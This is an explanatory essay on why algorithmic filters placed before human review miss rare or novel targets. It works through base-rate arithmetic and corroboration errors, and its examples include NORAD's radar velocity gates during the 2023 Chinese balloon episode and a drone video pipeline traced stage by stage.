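# How algorithmic filtering before human review fails in sensor analysis and intelligence work

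## What happens when an algorithm chooses what analysts see

In algorithmic filtering before human review, a computer program examines data first and a person then looks at what the program passes on. Intelligence agencies filter satellite images, drone video and databases of reports this way, air forces filter radar returns, and physicists filter particle detector output. Nearly everything the program discards is worthless, but the exceptions can be serious. When a Chinese balloon crossed North America in early 2023, attention soon turned to the filters that keep slow-moving objects off air-defence radar displays.

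### From raw data to report

In a two-stage pipeline, a program (the filter) selects items from raw data, and a person (the reviewer, sometimes called an analyst) accepts or rejects each one. A report then draws on the accepted items. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed an early form in factories, airliner flight decks and power-plant control rooms, where an automatic monitor alerts a human one. Morison and Woods (2016), in *Opening up the Black Box of Sensor Processing Algorithms through New Visualizations*, called the design the "alert/investigate" architecture and described it as widespread. They had studied eight analysts and scientists who worked with hyperspectral imagery, which records light in many narrow bands so that software can identify materials from a distance. David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University, is an author of both papers and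 of much of the criticism of such pipelines, so several works below share one school of thought.

In intelligence work, the filter sits near the beginning of a longer chain. *Ontology and Cognitive Outcomes* (Limbaugh, Landgrebe et al., 2020) describes the cycle that US agencies follow. A need for information sets a direction, agencies gather data, analysts process and exploit it, and the results go to the people who need them, whose new questions start the cycle again. An item that is filtered out during processing is missing from every later step, so it can't inform the questions people ask next.

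Machines have to do some of the selection, for reasons that Morison and Woods accept even though they criticise the design. People cannot interpret radar, sonar or hyperspectral data until software has transformed them. A sensor may also collect more than its communication link can carry, so selection has to happen next to the sensor. *What a gated sensing pipeline never looks at* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) starts with an aircraft whose link cannot carry video at all. There are also too few analysts. Limbaugh and colleagues quote a 2019 statement by the US Director of National Intelligence that data were growing exponentially while the workforce available to interpret them was not. At thirty seconds an item, one analyst would need more than four years of full-time work to look at a million items once.

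### A million items, a hundred of them relevant

A worked example shows what the standard measures mean. Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 items are relevant, so the base rate, the share of relevant items in the raw data, is 0.01%. Suppose also that the filter has a recall of 90%, so it passes on 90 of the 100 relevant items, and a false-alarm rate of 1%, so it also passes on 1% of the 999,900 irrelevant ones. Finally, suppose that the reviewer recognises 90% of the relevant items that arrive and wrongly accepts 1% of the irrelevant ones.

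| | Relevant items | Irrelevant items |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 100 | 999,900 |
| Filter discards | 10 | 989,901 |
| Filter passes on | 90 | 9,999 |
| Reviewer accepts | 81 | about 100 |

The filter classifies 99% of all items correctly, but more than 99% of what it passes on is irrelevant. Its precision, the share of relevant items among those it passes on, is 90 out of 10,089, or about 0.9%. Precision is this low because the base rate is low. If 10,000 of the million items were relevant, the same filter would pass on 9,000 relevant and 9,900 irrelevant items, and its precision would be about 48%. A test on a collection rich in relevant items can therefore make a filter look much better than it will be in service.

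The reviewer raises precision from 0.9% to about 45%, and the work shrinks from four years to roughly 84 hours. But the reviewer cannot raise recall. Overall recall is the product of the two stages' recall, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and even a perfect reviewer would find only 90 of the 100 relevant items, because the other ten never reach the reviewer. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) uses the same arithmetic in a model of computer-security alerts. Software alone has a detection probability of 0.984 and a false-alarm probability of 0.143. When an analyst with an accuracy of 90% reviews every alert, the false-alarm probability falls about twentyfold, to 0.007, but the detection probability also falls, to 0.885. Human review, often described as a safeguard against the machine's errors, protects only against false alarms. It cannot recover relevant items that the software discarded,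 and reviewers lose more by judging some relevant items irrelevant.

An obvious remedy is to let more through. Many filters give each item a score and pass on the items above a threshold, so lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. Suppose a lower threshold raises the filter's recall to 99% and its false-alarm rate to 5%. It now passes on 99 relevant and 49,995 irrelevant items, and the reviewer finds 89 relevant items instead of 81. For each of those eight extra finds, the reviewer has to read about 5,000 more items. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a miss does. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, explains that designers of alert filters are very cautious about suppressing alerts because a suppressed attack can do unlimited damage, while a false alarm takes up only an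 analyst's time.

The filter exists because analysts lack time, so a queue five times as long is a substantial burden. The example also assumes that the reviewer's 90% rate would hold with the longer queue, which seems doubtful. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025) describes public-health reviewers who faced thousands of statistical alerts a day, gave up on them, and went back to inspecting data by hand. A long queue may also encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Past some point, lowering the threshold probably does little more than shift misses from the filter to the reviewer.

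The number of misses is also hard to measure. An organisation can work out precision from its reviewers' decisions, since they have looked at everything the filter passed on. Recall also requires the number of relevant items among the discards, which nobody has looked at. An organisation can estimate that number by keeping and examining a random sample of the discards, called a discard sample, but at low base rates the sample has to be very large. In the example, ten of the 989,911 discards are relevant, about one in 99,000, so a sample of 1,000 would have about a 1% chance of containing any of them. Finding none in a sample of that size would be almost no evidence that the filter works.

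The ten misses are also unlikely to be a random tenth of the relevant items. Morison and Woods distinguish three sorts of hard target in sensor data: weak ones that barely differ from the background, masked ones that lie under some other material, and "confusors", background materials that resemble the target. Algorithms do well on strong, easy targets and poorly on these. An algorithm with 90% recall could therefore find nearly all of the easy targets and very few of the hard ones, and adversaries who want to avoid notice have every reason to make themselves hard to detect.

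### Failures that recall does not measure

The discussion so far has covered only whether the filter passes an item on or discards it. In practice, the filter usually also labels the item, for example by naming the material in a pixel or identifying a vehicle as a truck. That label can mislead the reviewer even if the item gets through.

Spectral matching software can hide plausible alternatives from an analyst. It compares the spectrum of each pixel with a library of known materials, scores every pairing by an angle from 0° (a perfect match) to 90° (a complete mismatch), and reports the best match. If a pixel lies 6° from an explosive and 7° from a common paint, the software computes both angles but shows the analyst only the name of the explosive and its score. The analyst never sees the paint, which is an alternative hypothesis, meaning another explanation that would also account for the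 data. Morison and Woods found that algorithms normally present their best answer with little beyond a confidence estimate to help an analyst think of others.

The confidence estimate is a poor substitute for the list of possible explanations. Suppose a classifier assigns 40% to one explanation, 35% to a second and 25% to a third. It reports only the first, which is more likely to be wrong than right. An analyst who sees "40%" knows to be careful but does not know what the alternatives are, and so cannot look for the observation that would distinguish the first explanation from the second. Raising the threshold does not help, because it removes uncertain items altogether and still shows the remaining labels without their alternatives.

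When analysts doubt an item, they usually look for corroboration, meaning evidence that does not share the item's source or its likely errors. Pipelines make it easy to mistake repetition for corroboration, because results that share a source appear separately on the reviewer's screen. For example, two algorithms may have processed the same image, or a database entry and a later report may both come from one informant.

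Bayes's rule in its odds form gives the size of the mistake. The rule multiplies the odds on a hypothesis before the evidence by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

If a hypothesis has prior odds of 1 to 100, an item that is ten times more likely to appear when the hypothesis is true than when it is false raises the odds to 1 to 10. A second, independent item of equal strength raises them to 1 to 1, a probability of 50%. But if the second item merely repeats the first, then given the first item, it was certain to appear whether or not the hypothesis is true. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the odds stay at 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. An analyst who counts the repeated item as independent will put the probability at 50% instead.

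Many real cases lie in between. Two algorithms that analyze the same image may use different methods and share only the image's flaws, in which case the second result deserves some weight. If, given the first result, the second is twice as likely when the hypothesis is true as when it is false, the odds rise from 1:10 to 1:5, a probability of about 17%. The likelihood ratio depends on the evidence the analyst already has, so the analyst must know where each item came from to estimate it. Even if the labels are accurate, the analyst can't do this when the pipeline delivers them without their origins.

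The filter can also distort the odds by leaving items out. In the earlier example with two independent items and even odds, a third item that was ten times more likely if the hypothesis was false would bring the odds back down to 1 to 10. A filter that searches for signs of the hypothesis is not designed to pass that item on. Morison and Woods use "corroboration" to mean a search for data that would confirm or reject an answer, and a reviewer who receives only matches can search only for data that would confirm it.

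When a filter that compares its input with known examples receives novel data, meaning data of a kind it was not designed or trained to recognise, it can either force them into the nearest category or score them low and set them aside. In the hyperspectral work, analysts were supposed to examine the unmatched data later but rarely did, because new data kept arriving. An interview published by the NYU Center for Data Science attributes the weakness with novel data to a "closed world" assumption, under which a machine treats the cases it already has as the only ones that exist. The researchers there were building software to detect misconduct in financial firms, and they asked financial analysts to think up forms of misconduct that the existing data did not contain.

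Novel data also make measured recall too high, because testers calculate it on examples that somebody has recognised and labelled. If the million items held 20 relevant ones of an unknown kind besides the 100 known ones, and the filter missed all 20, its true recall would be 90 out of 120, or 75%, but its measured recall would still be 90%. Adjusting the filter in response to complaints may not help much. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* describes a "prescriptive alerting fallacy", in which operators tune the alerts to match what reviewers expect, and the alerts then mostly catch anomalies reviewers already knew about.

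The paper proposes measuring how far data depart from what one would expect. This is a form of anomaly detection, which selects data because they differ from a model of what is normal, without reference to any known target. The National Academies' *A Decadal Survey of the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (2019) proposes a similar system for intelligence agencies, which would flag information that fits no existing model and leave an analyst to judge whether the information is irrelevant or the model needs replacing. Such systems let novel data reach a reviewer, but they also add to the reviewer's workload. Flagging the strangest 1% of a million items creates another queue of 10,000, and most strange items are faults, glitches or coincidences.

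### Organising data before selecting them

If each of these remedies ends in another queue, the problem may be more fundamental than the filter's settings. Woods, Patterson and Roth (2002) take this position in *Can We Ever Escape from Data Overload?* They argue that what a piece of data means depends on how it relates to the interests and expectations of the person looking at it, which change with the situation. They call this the problem of context sensitivity. A filter needs a definition of "relevant" before the data arrive, and often nobody can supply one until afterwards.

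Woods, Patterson and Roth (1998) make the argument at greater length in a US Air Force report of the same title, drawing on studies of shuttle mission control, flight decks, nuclear control rooms and operating theatres, and on interviews with intelligence analysts. Some designers see overload as clutter and respond by showing less, while others see it as too much work for the time available and hand tasks to software. Woods and his co-authors thought the second view was useful but incomplete. They thought the main difficulty was finding what is significant when no one knows beforehand which data will be informative.

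Their clearest example comes from the civil war in Zaire. Before 1997 Laurent Kabila was an obscure opposition figure, and any sensible ranking would have placed reports about him near the bottom. Then he emerged as leader of the rebellion, and his old ties to the leaders of Uganda and Rwanda became one of the keys to the war, so the same reports now mattered. In the same war, many dispatches reported that a town had fallen to the rebels. The fall of Lubumbashi meant control of mineral resources, the fall of Kasindi meant that Ugandan allies had crossed the border, and the fall of Kisangani meant that the rebels could beat government troops. A filter that matched on "town falls" would have treated all three alike.

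The same difficulty arises with machines, even though engineers understand them far better than they understand wars. Shortly before the Apollo 11 landing, flight controllers discovered that the same computer alarm code could signal something trivial or a reason to abort, depending on how often it recurred and what the other instruments showed. They wrote themselves short rules for combinations of these signs, which a ranking of the codes by importance could not have replaced.

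The authors conclude from this that organisation should precede selectivity. A system should first arrange the data around the objects, events and relationships in the field, and people should then direct their attention within that arrangement. The 1998 report distinguishes selection that works like a spotlight, which strengthens one part of the scene and leaves the rest visible, from selection that works like a gate, which hides the rest. People can notice a change at the edge of the scene and turn to it only if the edge is still visible.

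A printout from a radio telescope in Ohio shows both the appeal and the limits of having a person read the data from every channel. The telescope searched for signals from other civilisations. Every twelve seconds, its computer printed one character for each of fifty radio channels, giving the strength of the signal above the background, with letters for values over nine. In August 1977 the astronomer Jerry Ehman saw the sequence 6EQUJ5 in one channel's column and wrote "Wow!" beside it. A plain threshold would have caught the signal, which peaked at thirty times the background measure, because the observatory regarded anything above four or five as potentially significant. But the printout also showed that the neighbouring channels were quiet and that the signal's rise and fall matched the pattern of the telescope's antenna, which suggested a source fixed among the stars. The signal never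 returned, and its origin remained unexplained.

A printout like that holds 360,000 characters a day, which a patient person can scan, but with a million channels it would hold 7.2 billion. Nobody could look through that much data, however it was arranged, so the principle that organisation comes first seems impossible to follow. Even the 1977 printout reduced the data, because each character stood for twelve seconds of signal.

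The 1998 report concedes much of this reply. It grants that every approach to overload involves some selection, and it includes a case that counts against a simple reading of its own principle. Diagnostic programs of the mid-1980s had relied on people to pick out the significant findings. Once engineers connected them to live sensors, the programs pursued every change in the data and bogged down. They worked again only after their developers built a front-end layer to pick out the changes worth diagnosing. That layer was a filter, but a better one than a fixed list of priorities, because it selected changes that were unexpected given what was acting on the process at the time. In a shorter paper with Klaus Christoffersen, again under the same title, Woods, Patterson and colleagues (2002) add that theirs is "not an argument against using machine processing". They argue that any model of what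 matters will be approximate outside trivial settings, and that designers should plan for its failures.

Summarising a million items in one display, instead of filtering them, works badly when the relevant items are rare. If the million are divided into 1,000 groups of 1,000, a group that contains one relevant item differs from its neighbours by a tenth of one per cent. The item will stand out only if the grouping happens to follow the feature that makes it unusual, and choosing that grouping takes the same foresight as choosing a filter. The 1998 report lists this among the weaknesses of its own approach, because a designer who organises data around a model needs some way to know that it is the right model. The report's diagnosis rests on a broad base of field studies, but its remedy was still mostly a direction for research, with the complete set of techniques left to later work.

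The diagnosis seems to be a sound explanation of why fixed filters fail, but acting on it requires that the unselected data still exist. Old reports on Kabila can rank low in a database without harm if someone searches again when the situation changes. That is a demanding condition, because users have to suspect that something is there before they look for it. Woods and his co-authors raise this objection to designers who move "less important" data to a secondary screen and say that users can always call them up. The hyperspectral case supports the objection, since analysts rarely went back to the unmatched data. Still, a second search is possible when the data are kept. Where the link is too narrow to send everything or the storage too small to hold it, the filter's first decision is final. In the million-item example, an analyst who had learned something new could search an archive for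 the ten missing items, but if the system had deleted its discards, the limit would stay at 90.

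## Radar filters and the Chinese balloon of 2023

Air-defence radars use a simple filter that removes most objects moving too slowly to be aircraft or missiles. After a Chinese surveillance balloon crossed North America in early 2023, the United States and Canada relaxed that filter. Within days, US fighters shot down three objects that nobody could identify.

### How a velocity gate works

A radar sends out radio pulses and measures the echoes. Aircraft return echoes, but so do hills, waves, rain and flocks of birds, and operators call these unwanted echoes clutter. Speed is a convenient way to tell the two apart, because an object that moves towards or away from the radar changes the frequency of its echo. The size of this change, called the Doppler shift, is:

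Doppler shift = 2 × speed along the line of sight ÷ wavelength

For a radar with a wavelength of 10 centimetres, an airliner approaching at 250 metres per second shifts the frequency of the echo by 5,000 hertz, while a hillside does not shift it. A balloon drifting on a wind of 20 metres per second shifts it by at most 400 hertz, and by almost nothing if the wind carries the balloon across the beam. A velocity gate discards echoes whose shift corresponds to a speed below a set threshold. A threshold of 50 metres per second removes the echoes from both the hillside and the balloon but keeps the airliner's.

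General Glen VanHerck told reporters on 12 February 2023 that radar speed gates remove "low-speed clutter". At the time, he commanded US Northern Command and NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches the airspace of both countries. He said that a radar set to show everything from zero speed up to about 100 (he gave no unit) would produce much more information. Erickson (2023) reposted the Pentagon's transcript in *Melissa Dalton Assistant Secretary of Defense for Homeland Defense and Hemispheric Affairs*. Operators can also filter by altitude and, according to FlightGlobal, by size. FlightGlobal explains that all these filters are meant to stop wildlife and clouds from triggering alerts. In PBS's *U.S. reveals new details about flying objects and decision to shoot them*, Scott Clancy, a retired Canadian major general, says that raw radar data can overwhelm operators, so they remove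 whatever doesn't fit the threats they expect.

For decades the expected threat was a bomber. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes the North Warning System, a chain of radars across northern Canada and Alaska, as a Cold War relic designed for Soviet bombers. A velocity gate that discards slow objects would rarely discard a bomber, because bombers cannot fly slowly. But balloons and rain both move at the speed of the wind, so no speed threshold can keep the balloon and remove the rain. Altitude would separate them better, since the Chinese balloon flew above airliners, at heights that rain and birds seldom reach. But somebody has to think of slow, very high objects as a threat before writing a rule to keep them in the data.

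### The balloons NORAD missed and the one it tracked

NORAD did track the balloon of 2023. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Northern Command* (2023), VanHerck testified that he learned of it on 27 January and that his radars first detected it the next day, near St. Matthew Island in Alaska. On the evening of the 27th, he was already discussing a plan to intercept it with the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The first warning therefore came from a source other than his radars, and his operators presumably knew to look for something.

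The balloon drifted over Alaska and Canada and then back into the United States. VanHerck (2023) announced in *Statement from Gen. Glen VanHerck, Commander, North American Aerospace Defense Command* that US fighters had brought it down off South Carolina at 2:39 p.m. Eastern time on 4 February. Senator Roger Wicker complained at the hearing that VanHerck had no chance to give the Secretary of Defense his options until 1 February, the fifth day. His complaint was about human decisions, which no radar setting would have altered. VanHerck had judged that the balloon posed no physical military threat, and his standing authority to fire covered only hostile acts, such as launching a missile, and hostile intent, such as manoeuvring into an attacking position. He also saw an opportunity to gather intelligence on the balloon.

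At a briefing on 6 February, VanHerck answered questions about earlier Chinese balloons that had approached or crossed North America. "We did not detect those threats," he said, and he called the failure a "domain awareness gap". Intelligence agencies had recognised the flights afterwards through other means of collection, which he would not describe. Erickson (2023), who also reposted this briefing in *Gen. Glen VanHerck, Commander, North American Aerospace Defense Command*, counts four such flights, three during the Trump administration and one early in the Biden administration.

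His admission may also explain a political dispute in which several former senior Trump officials had denied knowing of any balloon incursions. Martinez and Seyler (2023), in *Chinese surveillance balloons during Trump, early Biden admin not spotted by NORAD*, suggest that the officials may never have heard of the incursions. When a filter misses something, no one has a track to report, and officials can deny in good faith that anything happened.

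Those flights allow a very rough estimate of recall. Of the five balloons that officials had acknowledged by early February 2023, NORAD detected one at the time, and only after its commander had heard about it from another source. One in five is probably too high, since the count excludes any balloons that the intelligence agencies also missed, and five cases are far too few for a reliable figure.

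It is less clear that the filter caused the misses. VanHerck did not mention filters when he admitted them on 6 February. The balloons might have passed outside radar coverage or returned echoes too weak to register. The White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre and National Security Council Coordinator* (2023) offered a physical explanation, that slow objects at high altitude are hard to detect if they have a small radar cross-section, meaning that they reflect radar weakly.

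The best evidence against the filter came later, in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the Mission, Activities, Oversight, and Budget* (2023) of the All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office, the Pentagon office that investigates unidentified objects. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who chaired the hearing, said the Defense Department had publicly acknowledged that it began to see such objects only when it opened its filters. Sean Kirkpatrick, the office's director, told her that his staff obtain radar data from before "the scrubbing and filtering" that prepares it for weapon and detection systems. The radars therefore collect more than operators see, and the gates probably hid some slow objects, but the testimony does not show that they hid any particular one of the four balloons.

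Old recordings might settle the question, if anyone kept them. Melissa Dalton, the assistant secretary of defense who briefed alongside VanHerck on 12 February, hoped that knowing more about the balloon would help officials review incidents they had overlooked. But Kirkpatrick told the senators that sensor data on unidentified objects had survived only by "happenstance", and that new instructions would require the armed services to retain such data.

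### What appeared when the gates opened

After the balloon, NORAD moved some of its velocity gates and began to pay more attention to high altitudes. John Kirby, the National Security Council's spokesman, said in a briefing broadcast by CNN (2023) that NORAD had changed the filters and the "gains", meaning the amplification of weak echoes. Ground radar picked up an object near Alaska on 9 February, according to the Department of War's *Pentagon Press Secretary Air Force Brig. Gen. Pat Ryder Holds an On-Camera* briefing, and a fighter shot it down the next day. Fighters shot down a second over Yukon on 11 February and a third over Lake Huron on 12 February. VanHerck believed neither of his commands had ever fired on anything in US airspace before that month.

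Officials were cautious about attributing the increase to the radar settings. Dalton said the changes "may at least partly explain" it, and VanHerck also mentioned the heightened alert. Gillibrand's "only" is a stronger claim than either of them made. The gates, the gain and the operators' vigilance all changed within a week, so nobody could say which had produced a given detection. Kirby's explanation, in DefenseScoop's *NORAD adjusts radar ‘gates’ to sharpen detection of anomalous objects* (2023), was that people who set a radar to look for something are more likely to find it.

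The Lake Huron object shows how little operators can learn from a radar track. At 4:45 p.m. Eastern time on 11 February, NORAD detected a contact about 70 miles north of the US border. It was not in touch with air traffic control, so VanHerck sent F-15s from Portland, Oregon, with a tanker. The fighters were in position over Montana at 7:04, shortly before dark, but had no data link to receive the ground radar's information. The pilots found nothing, and the radar operators then lost the track. Civil aviation authorities had never tracked the contact, and NORAD called it an anomaly.

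Several hours later an intermittent contact appeared farther east, heading for Wisconsin. VanHerck thought it was probably the same object. If so, a rule that required a second sensor to confirm the first would have dismissed a real target, because neither the civil system nor the fighters had found it. By the time a missile brought the object down, the operation had involved fighters from both countries, three tankers and an airborne radar aircraft.

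The pilots could not identify the three objects even at close range. The objects were small and drifted with the wind while the jets passed at hundreds of miles an hour, and VanHerck was reluctant to repeat the pilots' descriptions as fact. NORAD had already been scrambling fighters for years against radar tracks that they could not match to anything. Some of those tracks may have been birds or weather, and others remained unexplained.

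The military shot down the smaller objects more quickly than it had the balloon, although officials knew much less about them. When reporters asked why, Dalton said that the objects flew at heights where they might endanger civil aircraft, while the balloon had flown above that traffic. She also said that the military had acted out of caution because it could not identify the objects.

On 16 February, President Biden said that the intelligence agencies thought the three objects were most likely balloons belonging to companies, hobbyists or research institutions. Task & Purpose's *How balloon encounters revealed gaps in NORAD’s warning system* (2023) repeats a theory, first reported by Aviation Week, that the Yukon object was a hobby balloon from a club called the Northern Illinois Bottlecap Balloon Brigade. Neither country recovered any debris, so the theory remained unconfirmed. If the agencies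 were right, the new settings contributed to three false alarms in three days. Fighter jets fired at least one Sidewinder missile at each object, and Senator Jacky Rosen put the cost of each missile at close to half a million dollars.

NORAD may still have been right to loosen the filter, since the same settings might have revealed the four earlier balloons. But a velocity gate spares operators both the clutter and the work of identifying every harmless slow object in the sky. When NORAD opened the gates, fighter pilots had to do that identification.

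As a hypothetical example, suppose a looser gate adds 200 slow tracks a day across the continent, and one hostile balloon crosses each year. Operators would then have 73,000 extra tracks a year, all but one of them harmless. If they could explain 99% by checking flight plans, weather reports and registered balloon launches, 730 would remain, or two a day, and pilots would have to inspect them all to be sure of finding the balloon. Moving the gate would change the number of extra tracks, but better records and faster checks could also reduce the pilots' work by raising the share that operators can explain. At 99.9%, only 73 tracks a year would remain.

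Kirkpatrick's office gives some idea of what careful identification takes. Most of its cases come from military personnel, so they don't represent what the new radar settings revealed, but the analytical problem is similar. Staff first sort each case into a likely category, such as balloon or bird, and rank it by importance. A team of intelligence analysts and a team of scientists and engineers then examine it separately. The office resolves their disagreements, and a group of outside experts reviews the result before Kirkpatrick signs it. In April 2023 the office had more than 650 cases. It had prioritized about half, 20 to 30 were roughly halfway through the analysis, and only a handful had completed it.

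One of the resolved cases involved a video of a fast object that seemed to leave a trail, which everyone at first thought was truly anomalous. Analysts examined the video frame by frame and found that the object was a commuter aircraft and the trail was a sensor artefact. Many other cases stayed open because they lacked data, and a case based on a brief radar track with no picture is likely to stay open for the same reason.

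### Pathfinder and the search through discarded data

NORAD was already working on another approach before the balloon. Its Pathfinder programme uses machine learning to combine raw data from separate sensors. NORAD developed it with the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon organisation that adapts commercial technology. Two of the command's generals wrote that the software was finding "information buried in the data" from old sensors, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In GovCIO Media's *AI Helps USNORTHCOM Mission with Rapid Distribution of Data*, VanHerck said that the command had previously processed only 2% of the data available from radars across Canada and Alaska, and that Pathfinder took in all of it.

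The 2% figure describes only the volume of data, and most of the other 98% presumably contained nothing of interest. The filter in the earlier million-item example passed on about 1% of its data and still caught 90% of the relevant items. Judging Pathfinder requires knowing how many additional targets it finds and how many additional false alarms it produces.

In 2015 a gyrocopter, a very light aircraft with an unpowered rotor, flew into the Washington area, and no single system monitoring the region detected it. Air Force Times' *NORAD is using artificial intelligence to see the threats it used to* (2021) reports that NORAD later ran the recorded data from that day through Pathfinder, software that combines data from different sensors, and it found the gyrocopter easily. This is good evidence that the information was in the data and that combining sensors could extract it. But NORAD knew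 the recording contained a gyrocopter, so this single replay is a poor guide to how often the software would raise an alert on an ordinary day, or whether it would recognise something unlike a gyrocopter.

Pathfinder did not prevent the events of 2023 either. Two years after the gyrocopter replay, NORAD was still adjusting velocity gates to find slow objects. Task & Purpose reported that Mike Dumont, a retired vice admiral and former deputy commander at Northern Command, said at the time that the military had no central point for integrating its warning sensors. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, VanHerck was still saying in March 2023 that he hoped eventually to use artificial intelligence to detect threats. This suggests that Pathfinder was not yet doing this work across the whole network, whatever it could do in a trial.

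Host's *US Air Force contracts Kinetica for NORAD/NORTHCOM Pathfinder data fusion effort* reports a five-year contract worth up to $100 million for the database that handles the programme's incoming data. Defense Daily's *NORAD/NORTHCOM Pathfinder Algorithms Used in Middle East for Target Identification* reports that US Central Command also used the algorithms to identify drones. Lieutenant General Gregory Guillot, Central Command's deputy commander, explained that the software works on data that radars discard as clutter to avoid confusing the operator. He was probably speaking at the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Consider the Nominations of* (2023) hearing on his appointment to succeed VanHerck. His is the plainest official account of the problem with the gates, which is that the radar receives the echo but the filter keeps it from the operator.

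Kirkpatrick's office was comparing unfiltered radar data with pilots' reports. It hoped to learn how unusual objects appear on radar and to write algorithms to recognize them. He told the senators that people had identified some of the things that fell outside the filters' ranges, but that having people do this permanently would cost too much. Under his plan, the filters would distinguish objects more finely than a speed limit can. Unlike anomaly detection, the plan would still require somebody to notice and describe each kind of object first.

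Pathfinder's status in 2025 and 2026 is uncertain. Aviation Week's *NORTHCOM Transitioning To Maven Data-Sharing Platform* reports that Guillot, after taking over at NORAD and Northern Command, announced that Northern Command was moving to the Maven Smart System, a platform for sharing targeting, logistical and other live data between commands. The move did not necessarily end Pathfinder, because sharing data between headquarters is a different task from searching radar clutter, and it is unclear whether Maven took over any of Pathfinder's work.

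New radars are the slower part of the fix. By early 2023, Congress had funded four over-the-horizon radars, and Canada planned two more. These radars bounce signals off the upper atmosphere to detect objects far beyond the range of an ordinary radar. VanHerck told the Senate in March 2023 that fielding them would normally take eight to ten years, or perhaps four to five with extra money for a test system, which meant 2027 at the earliest. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NORAD Boss*, he calls them only one piece of the solution. Their signals reach targets from above, with the ground or sea behind, and they rely on the Doppler shift to separate the target from that background, so slow objects remain hard to detect.

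The US military was still looking for better radar processing in December 2025, when its research agency, DARPA, invited proposals for *Frosty*, a programme to develop new ways of sensing in the Arctic, including new radar algorithms. Its targets are low-flying aircraft and slow-moving ships rather than high-altitude balloons, but the ships pose the same problem as the balloon did because they move at speeds that a velocity gate is designed to filter out.

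## A drone video pipeline traced stage by stage

Unlike the radar gates of 2023, which applied one fixed rule to every echo, a camera drone can run several filters in a row, and one of them can learn what is normal during the flight. In a preprint of September 2026, Venkat and Anjali tested such a pipeline, built for a drone whose radio link has too little bandwidth for video. They traced individual events through the software to the stage where each one stopped. They staged seven events in a car park, and the corrected software reported one.

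### From video frames to a short message

An object detector, a program trained on labelled pictures, examines the video several times a second and draws a box around each object it recognises. A tracker links the boxes from one frame to the next, so a car that appears in fifty frames counts as one car with a history, called a track. The software uses the track to calculate how fast the object is moving across the picture, in pixels per second, and how long it has stayed in one place.

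Next, a model of normal activity scores the object's location. The model starts each flight empty, learns from moving objects, and gives high scores to places where it has recorded little movement. A location passes if it scores at least 0.55. The model needs 120 observations before the software can use it, so a flight over a quiet site may end before the software can make any finding that depends on location.

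If the object passes these structural tests, a gate determines whether to run a second neural network, which compares the object's picture with a written description of what the operator wants to find. Venkat and Anjali call this the semantic stage. The gate skips the comparison if the track has not changed since the last comparison, if that comparison was very recent, or if the evidence against the object is already too strong to reverse.

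The last stage keeps a running score for each track. It adds an increment at every tick of the detector, and the drone transmits a finding when the score reaches 3.807. The method follows the sequential test that the statistician Abraham Wald described in 1945, in which an inspector examines items one at a time and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Wald's score is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, so adding scores has the same effect as multiplying likelihood ratios in Bayes's rule. His upper boundary is:

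boundary = ln((1 − miss rate) ÷ false-alarm rate)

A miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 2% give ln(45), or 3.807. This matches the pipeline's boundary, but other pairs of rates would too.

Recall multiplies across these stages, so five stages that each independently kept 90% of the relevant events would together keep only 59% of them.

### Where three events stopped

Flight 0104 lasted 211 seconds and contained four staged events. The first version of the software reported one of them, a silver sedan, and raised no false alarms. Venkat and Anjali then used a tick-by-tick log of 3,187 rows to find out what had happened to the other three.

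One event produced no track. The later stages had nothing to work on, so lowering their thresholds would have made no difference.

The place test removed a pickup that stayed parked throughout the flight. Its location scored 0.129, far below the required 0.55, because the pickup itself had made activity there look normal. An invented formula, not the one in the preprint, shows how this can happen. Suppose that

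rarity = 1 ÷ (1 + n/10)

where n is the number of observations the model has collected at that location. An unused spot has a rarity of 1. Solving for n gives n = 10 × (1/rarity − 1), so the spot fails the test at the ninth observation, and a rarity of 0.129 corresponds to about 68. A pickup that stands there for the whole flight could supply all 68 itself. The longer it waits, the more normal its location becomes, even though an operator may be looking for precisely the vehicle that waits too long.

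Engineers have known about this problem, called absorption, since at least the 1990s. Many surveillance systems compare each frame with a background image, often a running average of past frames, and treat the differences as objects. *Image Segmentation in Video Sequences* (2013) describes how a vehicle that slows down or stops corrupts the background image, after which detection fails completely. If each new frame contributes 1% to the average, a stationary car makes up half of the background at its location after 69 frames, or 14 seconds at five frames a second. A smaller contribution would delay this but make the background adapt more slowly to changing light. *Moving Objects Detection with a Moving Camera* (2020) explains that the same learning rate controls both.

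To guard against absorption, Venkat and Anjali had their model learn only from tracks above a minimum speed. This should have excluded a parked pickup but didn't, apparently because the tracker measured speed wrongly.

The remaining event passed the structural tests at 539 ticks, but its score reached only 3.192. On Wald's scale, that would be evidence of about 24 to 1, short of the required 45 to 1, though the score did not measure the strength of the evidence as Wald's test requires. A slightly lower boundary would have let the event through, but would also have allowed some more false alarms.

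### One answer counted 120 times

Wald's boundaries assume that each increment brings independent evidence. On flight 0104, the software added 1,443 increments, but the semantic model ran only 12 times. Between runs, the software reused the model's last answer, so each answer counted about 120 times on average. The gate recorded 1,431 skipped comparisons, 1,374 because a track had not changed and 57 because a score was too low to recover. Even when the gate skipped a comparison because a new look was unlikely to reveal anything, the software added the old answer to the score again.

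A repeated answer should add nothing to the score. If each repeat of a favourable answer instead adds 0.02, that single answer will push the score to the boundary after 191 ticks, or about 38 seconds at five ticks a second. If an engineer halves the detector rate to save power, it will take 76 seconds, and a car that drives off after a minute will go unreported. Venkat and Anjali acknowledge this dependence on the detector rate, so they do not present the rates in Wald's formula as error rates.

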